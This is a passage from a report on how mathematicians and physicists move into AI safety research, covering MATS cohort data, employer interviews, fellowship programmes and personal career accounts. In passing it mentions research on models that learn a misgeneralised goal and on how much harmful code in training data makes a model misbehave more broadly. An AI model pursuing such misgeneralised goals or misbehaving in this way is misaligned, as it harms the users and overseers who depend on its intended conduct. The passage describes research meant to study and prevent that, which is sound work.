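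MATS's summary doesn't report results by field of study, although MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports them by gender and race. The mathematics score is the nearest substitute for field of study, but engineers and economists can do well on it too. MATS has also interviewed employers, who are better placed to know what the jobs require.

### An error in the education figures

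Level of education is the closest thing to academic background that MATS tracks across all five cohorts. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that the share of applicants with bachelor's degrees has grown and the share with doctorates has fallen modestly, but its own table shows something different. The total below includes the few applicants with no college education.

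| Cohort | Applications | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7.0 | 878 | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

The bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%, and the doctoral share rose in every cohort until the last, when it apparently dropped from 28% to 8%. But the figures for that cohort add up to only 75%, leaving out about 550 applicants, so the drop is not good evidence that people with doctorates have lost interest. Perhaps the application form changed and the analysis left out one of the new answers, such as "doctoral student". If all the missing applicants belonged in the doctoral group, its share would be 33% and the rise would have continued.

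Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* explains why the field prefers easy problems through a story about two new researchers who join a programme such as MATS fresh from a computer science course at a mid-ranking university. A reviewer objected that Wentworth had got several checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS scholars. In the earlier table, over half the applicants to cohort 6.0, which ran in 2024, were at master's or doctoral level. The table covers applicants rather than scholars and doesn't give their subjects, but the reviewer was probably right that Wentworth's example wasn't typical.

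### Invitations to mathematicians

When the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute announced its programme for late 2025, it noted that mathematicians who want to help often don't know where to begin. One of the programme's main aims was to work out, with advice from people developing AI, which questions mathematicians should ask. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, was one of the few speakers on experimental work.

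Other organisers have tried to match projects to what mathematicians already know. In 2026, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub invited mathematics students at Oxford to apply for a mentoring programme with more than 20 projects. The projects it picked out for them included one that uses category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about structures and the relations between them.

Levine (2026), a mathematician at Cornell, arranged the long survey *Math for AI Safety* by mathematical field so that readers can turn directly to their own. It includes eight open problems that require no experience in AI safety. The survey appeals to what Levine calls the civic mathematician, who asks which theorems would most help humanity deal with its own technology.

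Several of the problems continue research that began with trained networks. One is to find how likely a network trained on a particular group is to learn each of the group's representations. Wu and colleagues had partly explained why networks learn some representations more often than others. Another problem, which combines the research on modular addition with singular learning theory, is to determine whether the solutions with the lowest learning coefficient must use waves, as Nanda's network did. The smallest interesting case is addition modulo 5 with nine neurons, which a mathematician could tackle without training a network.

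A third problem concerns goal misgeneralisation, which the mouse in the grid world illustrated. Suppose an agent on a line learns to collect a coin that is always at the right-hand end. "Go to the coin" and "move right" work equally well in training. If the coin instead appears in a random position in a small fraction *ε* of the training runs, what is the probability that a two-layer network still learns to move right? For the simplest linear policies, the answer is known to depend on how the input represents the scene, not on the random starting parameters. For a network with just two neurons in its hidden layer, nobody knows the answer even when *ε* is zero.

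A proof about two neurons could identify which features of the training data matter, and an engineer could then test those in larger networks, but the proof wouldn't predict what a large model will do. Levine recommends one course, ARENA, for learning the engineering and another, the Iliad Intensive, for the theory. The Iliad Intensive lasts a month and is intended for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. A mathematician who took only the theory course could contribute to many of Levine's problems but would still need the engineering to do empirical safety research.

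Starting from each reader's own field makes the move into AI safety easier, but it also encourages people to choose problems that suit their tools. Segerie criticised Aaronson for choosing problems this way, and the physics hackathon tried to prevent it. Levine's approach probably attracts more mathematicians but makes their work somewhat less useful.

AI systems are also changing what mathematicians can usefully do. One night in July 2026, an AI model wrote about 200 pages of proposed open problems while Levine slept. A second model checked whether each problem was open, clearly stated and relevant to safety, and those that passed began a public collection. While checking one of them, the second model found a gap in Andrew Critch's published proof about when programs that can read each other's code will cooperate. Critch then corrected the theorem's assumptions.

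If AI systems can write such problems and find errors in published proofs, people may contribute more by deciding what to prove. Levine gives the example of an AI tool for proving inequalities. It could correctly prove a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted because nobody had defined the task properly. It could also score well on a benchmark of standard exercises but fail on the one difficult step a mathematician needed. Spotting such failures takes mathematical judgement, which evaluations also increasingly require of subject experts.

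### Tsimerman and the Mathematical AI Safety Institute

The most prominent mathematician to make the move is Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, but worries that mathematics is in jeopardy.

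Within days of the award, Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI. Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, reports that Tsimerman considers AI safety the most important issue of our time and thinks the best place to work on it is inside an AI company. mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026) describes Tsimerman's decision to leave a professorship for OpenAI's safety team. The podcast TOE describes the departure from academia as temporary and says Tsimerman is grieving over it.

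Tsimerman has both the ability that Wentworth wants and the motivation that Segerie found more important. But one success would be very weak evidence about mathematical training in general, because Fields medallists are extremely highly selected. A failure would also be weak evidence, as Aaronson's time at OpenAI was.

Daniel Murfet, who moved to Timaeus in early 2025, is a more useful example because there is already research to judge. According to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, the questions he and Hoogland now offer to fellows are largely experimental. One is how much harmful code a model's training data can contain before the model starts to misbehave more generally. Answering them means training and testing language models.

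Encouraging mathematicians to join AI companies could backfire if they haven't considered the risks beforehand. A mathematician hired for a safety team may make models more capable, either because the company needs that more or because the same result serves both purposes. For example, the funder who talked to Kaplan wanted physicists to help reduce the risks of AI. Kaplan's scaling laws do give some warning of more capable models, but they also helped companies decide how to build them.

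Nichols reports that Tsimerman welcomed an open letter in which employees of leading AI companies called for a way to pause or slow AI development. Levine raises the possibility that the safest course is not to build the most powerful systems until there is a sound science of AI. Mathematicians who know only that AI companies offer interesting problems and high salaries may accept a job without encountering these arguments.

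Mathematicians also have an independent option, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which Tsimerman announced in September 2026 as its co-founder and scientific director. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that MAISI will bypass academic peer review to publish new ideas as quickly as possible. This could work if other researchers check the results soon afterwards. In both the scaling-law and group-arithmetic research, other teams took between one and four years to find the mistakes by training their own networks. MAISI's first research semester starts in January 2027, so it has no results yet.

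## Reports from employers and from people who made the move

Fellowship records mostly end when the fellowship does, but employers see how newcomers do afterwards. MATS has twice interviewed employers about whom they want to hire, though neither report breaks the answers down by degree. People who moved from mathematics or physics describe their training in much more detail, but each knows only their own case.

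### Whom employers wanted in 2024

In early 2024, MATS staff held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The write-up by yams, Jones and colleagues describes three types of people in technical AI safety. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose what to try next. Connectors link experiments to theory and come up with new research agendas. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to do some of it, but mostly manage people and projects.

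| Who was hiring or funding | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Few organisations were looking for Connectors. A small one usually exists to pursue its founder's idea, so it needs people to test that idea rather than come up with new ones. One interviewee complained of plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Yet many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to become Connectors. In the comments on the report, yams recalled interviewees asking for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

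A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the report, saying that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire. They added that research engineers mattered more than the report suggested, since one of the team's main papers that year would have been impossible without them. yams replied that one good manager makes room for five to ten Iterators, so a team can need fewer managers than Iterators even when managers are its most important hires.

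Another commenter thought that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need was a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. This is a serious limitation, because someone with a good new agenda might found an organisation, and interviews with current hiring managers can't cover organisations that don't exist yet.

### What had changed by late 2025

John Teichman of MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Iterators were still most in demand for technical research, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments.

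The meaning of "Connector" had also changed. In 2024 it covered anyone who linked theory to experiments, but in the later report it means only people who create entirely new research paradigms. The forecast is therefore less encouraging than it sounds for the would-be Connectors whom nobody wanted to hire in 2024.

The main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. Employers who can't spare anyone to train a newcomer hire only people who need little supervision, and they can't make many mistakes. They therefore trust the word of a colleague who has worked with the candidate over credentials, interviews or even publications. They give little weight to academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

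Ten years of building a reputation in physics may therefore help a physicist very little. A fellowship lets someone in the new field see them work. MATS runs such a fellowship and asks for donations at the end of the report, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but other organisations also hire people after seeing them work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tries to explain mathematically what networks do, usually has people visit for ten weeks before offering them a job.

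Employers named two main gaps in technical skills. Candidates struggled to navigate large codebases and to coordinate with others working on them. They also lacked research taste, meaning knowing which questions are promising, how large to make a project and what to leave out. Some employers found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision.

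The largest AI companies also separate safety research from building its results into their products. They fill most of the product jobs with their existing engineers, who have years of industry experience, so a mathematician or physicist is much more likely to be hired for research.

MATS describes this report as a synthesis of interview impressions rather than a quantitative study, and MATS chose the organisations itself. When a commenter asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the report's author said MATS hadn't formally checked. Both reports record what employers say they want, but neither follows up on the people those employers hired.

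### Where mathematicians and physicists might fit

The two reports don't discuss degrees, so matching degrees to these types is inference. A pure mathematician used to long solitary problems who writes little code looks most like an inexperienced Connector, the type employers wanted least in 2024. But according to yams and colleagues, most Connectors can design and run experiments, so a mathematician who can't may not fit any of the three types.

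Physicists are probably closer to Iterators. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and has a doctorate in quantum physics, said on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that he had been an Iterator as a doctoral student. He took established theories, proposed new hypotheses and tested them in new ways, but wasn't inventing new kinds of science. Most physics doctorates fit that description. Iterators get results faster, though, often several in a day, while a physicist may wait months for one.

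Haimes passed on a friend's worry that fellowships were training paralegals when the field needed lawyers. Kidd disagreed because he thought an Iterator has strong research taste and comes up with original hypotheses within an existing field. Still, Haimes had met one or two MATS alumni who had excellent technical skills but were weaker at testing a hypothesis rigorously. Experimental physicists may have an advantage in that kind of testing.

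A particle physicist from a large collaboration might also make a good Amplifier, having coordinated work among many people and institutions. Kidd himself left research for this kind of work, wanting more time with people than his research allowed, and he says many Amplifiers are researchers who burned out. He also thinks his doctorate helped funders trust MATS when it was new, though this benefit came from the credential rather than from anything he learned.

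According to an estimate by yams and colleagues, someone starting outside the field can take six months or more to become a useful Iterator. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises allowing about a year for retraining and job hunting together.

Some of the ways employers identify Iterators may disadvantage mathematicians. If two postdocs have spent the same time in academia, yams and colleagues suggest that the one with substantially more papers or code contributions of similar quality is the better Iterator. Pure mathematicians tend to publish slowly and may have no public code. The report also recommends looking at how quickly people finish the CodeSignal test, but MATS later found that scores on that test were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings.

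### What Anthropic and MATS say about backgrounds

AI companies often say they don't require a background in machine learning. Anthropic describes AI research as an empirical science with "as much in common with physics and biology" as with computer science. Its *Join the team* page lists physics first among its staff's backgrounds.

An earlier Anthropic residency took people with non-traditional backgrounds for 6 to 12 months. Applicants needed to know Python, linear algebra and calculus, be able to implement basic deep learning, and have significant experience in research or software engineering. A computational physicist could have met these requirements after some months of study. A pure mathematician would probably have found the programming hardest.

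Individual job advertisements are more restrictive. Anthropic has asked for interpretability research engineers who have at least 5 to 10 years' experience building software and prefer fast collaborative projects to long solo ones. Another Anthropic job, researching how to build and train models, required an advanced degree in computer science, machine learning or a related field. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* role is for people who want to build and run "elegant and thorough machine learning experiments". A company can sincerely not care what people studied and still reject most physicists because they lack engineering experience.

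Theoretical work is the main exception. For its 2026 theory track, MATS lists mathematics and theoretical physics among the fields that have produced strong candidates, but says that background matters less than evidence of hard formal work. One project in the track explicitly requires knowledge of statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics. Simplex asks for significant experience in either research or engineering, and accepts a doctorate in any field.

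### Physicists who moved

Mike Winer, whose background is in statistical physics according to MATS's *Michael Winer (Mike Winer)*, took almost three years to move to ARC. In *AI chased me from academia*, he recalls panicking in 2023 about AI overtaking him, then asking a friend at ARC how he could help and getting a giant reading list. During a week-long visit, Winer worked on approximating a random matrix's permanent, a relative of the determinant. He could do the mathematics but couldn't explain what it had to do with AI safety.

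Winer then took a job at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, one of the best places in the world for theoretical physics, and spent much of 2024 working with a mathematician there on the theory of neural networks. He now has mixed feelings about that year. He was trying to do something like alignment research that would also count as academic work, but academics didn't receive the papers well, and the papers were no use for alignment. He learned some machine-learning theory, though, that nobody at ARC had formally studied.

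A ten-week visit to ARC in 2025 went much better. Winer wrote down every step that ARC's plan needed, guessed each step's probability given the ones before, and multiplied them to get an 8.5% chance of success, which he asks readers to treat only as an order of magnitude. He had expected such a low figure to put him off, but another visitor pointed out that an 8.5% chance of protecting everyone from rogue AI was a very big deal. After a semester of trying to do both jobs, he left Princeton for ARC.

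Winer says he still uses physics at ARC, including tensor networks and the replica trick, a method from the theory of disordered magnets. His case is an example of content transfer, although ARC's work is much more theoretical than most jobs in interpretability or evaluation. In 2023, knowing the techniques wasn't enough because he didn't understand the problem. His essay is also partly meant to persuade readers to apply to ARC.

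Winer later invited a doctoral student in statistical physics to visit. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), the student describes two weeks of small projects that ARC had chosen to suit a statistical physicist. The larger aim is to analyse a network and estimate how often it does something harmful, at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs. If a model does nothing harmful on three million random inputs, one can be about 95% confident that the chance of harm per input is below one in a million. That bound is too weak for a model with billions of users, and testing can't show that the chance is anywhere near as low as 10<sup>−30</sup>.

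Analysis might make it possible to estimate very small probabilities of harm. If harm requires three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10<sup>−10</sup>, the chance of all three is below 10<sup>−30</sup>. But if the conditions aren't independent and one strange input could trigger all three, the chance might be as high as 10<sup>−10</sup>. Statistical physicists have long experience of calculating averages over far more states than anyone could list, and of checking when they can treat parts of a system as independent, so it makes sense that ARC wants them. The student enjoyed the visit, but two weeks on specially chosen problems can't show whether the skills would carry over to a permanent job.

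Other physicists found the move much quicker. *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025) is by a Berkeley postdoc who took a first job in AI at Anthropic in October 2024 and immediately worked on what became Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It mentions no retraining. It compares AI to the 17th-century study of gases, when Boyle found how pressure depends on volume although nobody knew what heat was. The postdoc carried over the habit of looking for regularities by systematic experiment without waiting for a theory.

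The postdoc left Anthropic for Google DeepMind after a year. Disagreement with Anthropic's public statements about China accounted for about 40% of the decision, and most of the other reasons were confidential. The postdoc's work seems to have been mainly about making models more capable, so it is better evidence about machine learning in general than about safety research.

Imbue (2023), an AI company, profiled its employee Ellie, who gave up physics after what she called "almost a period of grief" and entered AI through a residency at OpenAI. She found the move relatively easy, because knowledge in AI is "very broad but less deep" and newcomers can get up to speed in a subfield fairly quickly. A company profile is unlikely to dwell on an employee's difficulties. But Ellie and the postdoc both joined organisations that could give them problems and colleagues immediately, which may explain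 much of the difference between their experiences and Winer's three years.

### Those who found it harder

Safety research can feel unfamiliar even to people who have worked in machine learning in industry. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, a physicist with that experience describes entering a "fundamentally different complexity regime".

Joshua Batson, who leads Anthropic's work on circuits in language models, has a similar view. Batson (2026), in *Interpretability*, compared untrained networks to physical systems, which field theory and random matrices can describe, and trained networks to living things, full of accidents from their history. Researchers still lack a strong theory of why training produces the structures they find. Batson trained in pure mathematics but worked on genomics and microscopy before joining Anthropic, according to the introduction to his *On the Biology of a Large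 Language Model*. Several years with messy biological data may have prepared him better for interpretability than mathematics did, though he could hardly separate their effects himself.

Some mathematicians are put off AI safety research before they start. In the 2022 post *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*, a pure mathematician who had taken a semester of machine learning and read about five safety papers wrote that "none of it appeals". This person's motivation depended far more on how elegant the mathematics was than on how useful the problem was. Nothing in the post suggests a lack of ability, which fits Segerie's experience that interest in the problem mattered more than talent.

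Accounts from people who tried for years and failed are much rarer. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is one, but its author is a philosophy graduate who wanted to work on AI policy. After five years as a software developer and then a master's in international affairs, the author applied for every suitable job and got no interviews. The author advises readers to look for a good survey of people who have tried the move instead of relying on one person's story. No such survey of mathematicians and physicists seems to exist.

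Even an honest and detailed memoir can't show what the degree contributed. Winer, for example, doesn't know how he would have done at ARC with a doctorate in computer science. Personal contacts may have mattered as much as physics training, since a friend introduced Winer to ARC and he then invited the student.

### Learning foundations first or starting with experiments

Nanda advises newcomers to interpretability to spend at most a month on the basics, which include building a small transformer and using standard techniques such as probes. He then recommends a few weeks of projects lasting one to five days each, followed by projects of a week or two, of which only the best are continued. Many mathematicians and physicists instead try to learn machine learning from its foundations, as they usually learn a subject. Nanda considers linear algebra by far the most useful mathematics for interpretability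 and generally advises against learning other areas for it. A common mistake among academics is to read papers for months before writing any code.

The argument is that people improve quickly at writing and debugging experiments because they find out within minutes or hours whether they got it right. Learning to choose good problems is slower because it takes months or years to find out whether a choice was good. Nanda suggests relying on a mentor's judgement at first, and practising on published papers by reading the introduction, predicting the methods and results, and then checking those predictions.

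After a month of basics, people could easily run many experiments and believe the wrong results. To guard against this, Nanda advises treating every result as false until proven otherwise, especially the exciting ones. Mathematicians already treat conjectures this way, but they have to learn which mistakes are common in experiments on networks, and they can learn that only by making some of them or watching other people do so.

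Terenin was a confident software engineer who returned to academia in 2018, planning to spend the first few years building fundamental skills, mainly mathematics, before contributing to machine learning (Terenin, 2026). Eight years later, after mostly theoretical research, Terenin turned down several assistant professorships and left academia. The plan evidently worked as preparation for theory, but few people who want to reduce the risks of AI would feel they had several years to spare.

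Nanda's advice is probably right for empirical interpretability, where the mathematics is mostly linear algebra that physicists and mathematicians already know. They lack practical skills, and weak engineering is one of the most common reasons Nanda's team turns down otherwise promising researchers. The advice suits theoretical work less well. Nobody could have learned enough algebraic geometry in a month to apply Hironaka's theorem to neural networks, and Winer's year of machine-learning theory gave him something his colleagues at ARC lacked.

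### How AI changes the value of each skill

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, which should help mathematicians who code slowly. But employers told MATS in late 2025 that senior engineers used these tools much better than junior ones. Senior engineers notice when a model's code is badly designed and tell the model what to fix. Junior engineers often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later.

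Badly designed code does little harm in a small experiment that runs once, as long as the result is correct. A physicist with modest programming skills can therefore do much more alone than a few years ago. In a company's shared codebase, the same person may be worse off than before, because judging code takes more experience than writing it. Nanda also expects deep engineering skill to be harder to automate than the ability to put together a quick experiment.

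AI models also prove hard theorems now, so a mathematician who joins a safety team mainly to prove things competes with them. The skill of deciding what to prove, as in Levine's examples, should stay useful for longer.

Employers expected research taste to become more valuable as AI takes over execution. That forecast may already be out of date, because in Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026), an AI model chose experiments more efficiently than recruited human experts.

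Research taste also includes deciding which task is worth doing, and models seem weaker at that than at choosing the next experiment on a given task, judging by the evaluations they designed for METR. Physicists and mathematicians have no obvious advantage in choosing safety problems either, as Winer found on his first visit to ARC.

The employers MATS interviewed expected that demand would fall within two to five years for junior people who mainly carry out experiments. A newcomer from physics would normally learn to judge code and develop research taste in such a job. If employers stop offering these jobs, people will have to learn those skills before they apply, and the shortage of senior researchers who could teach them may get worse.
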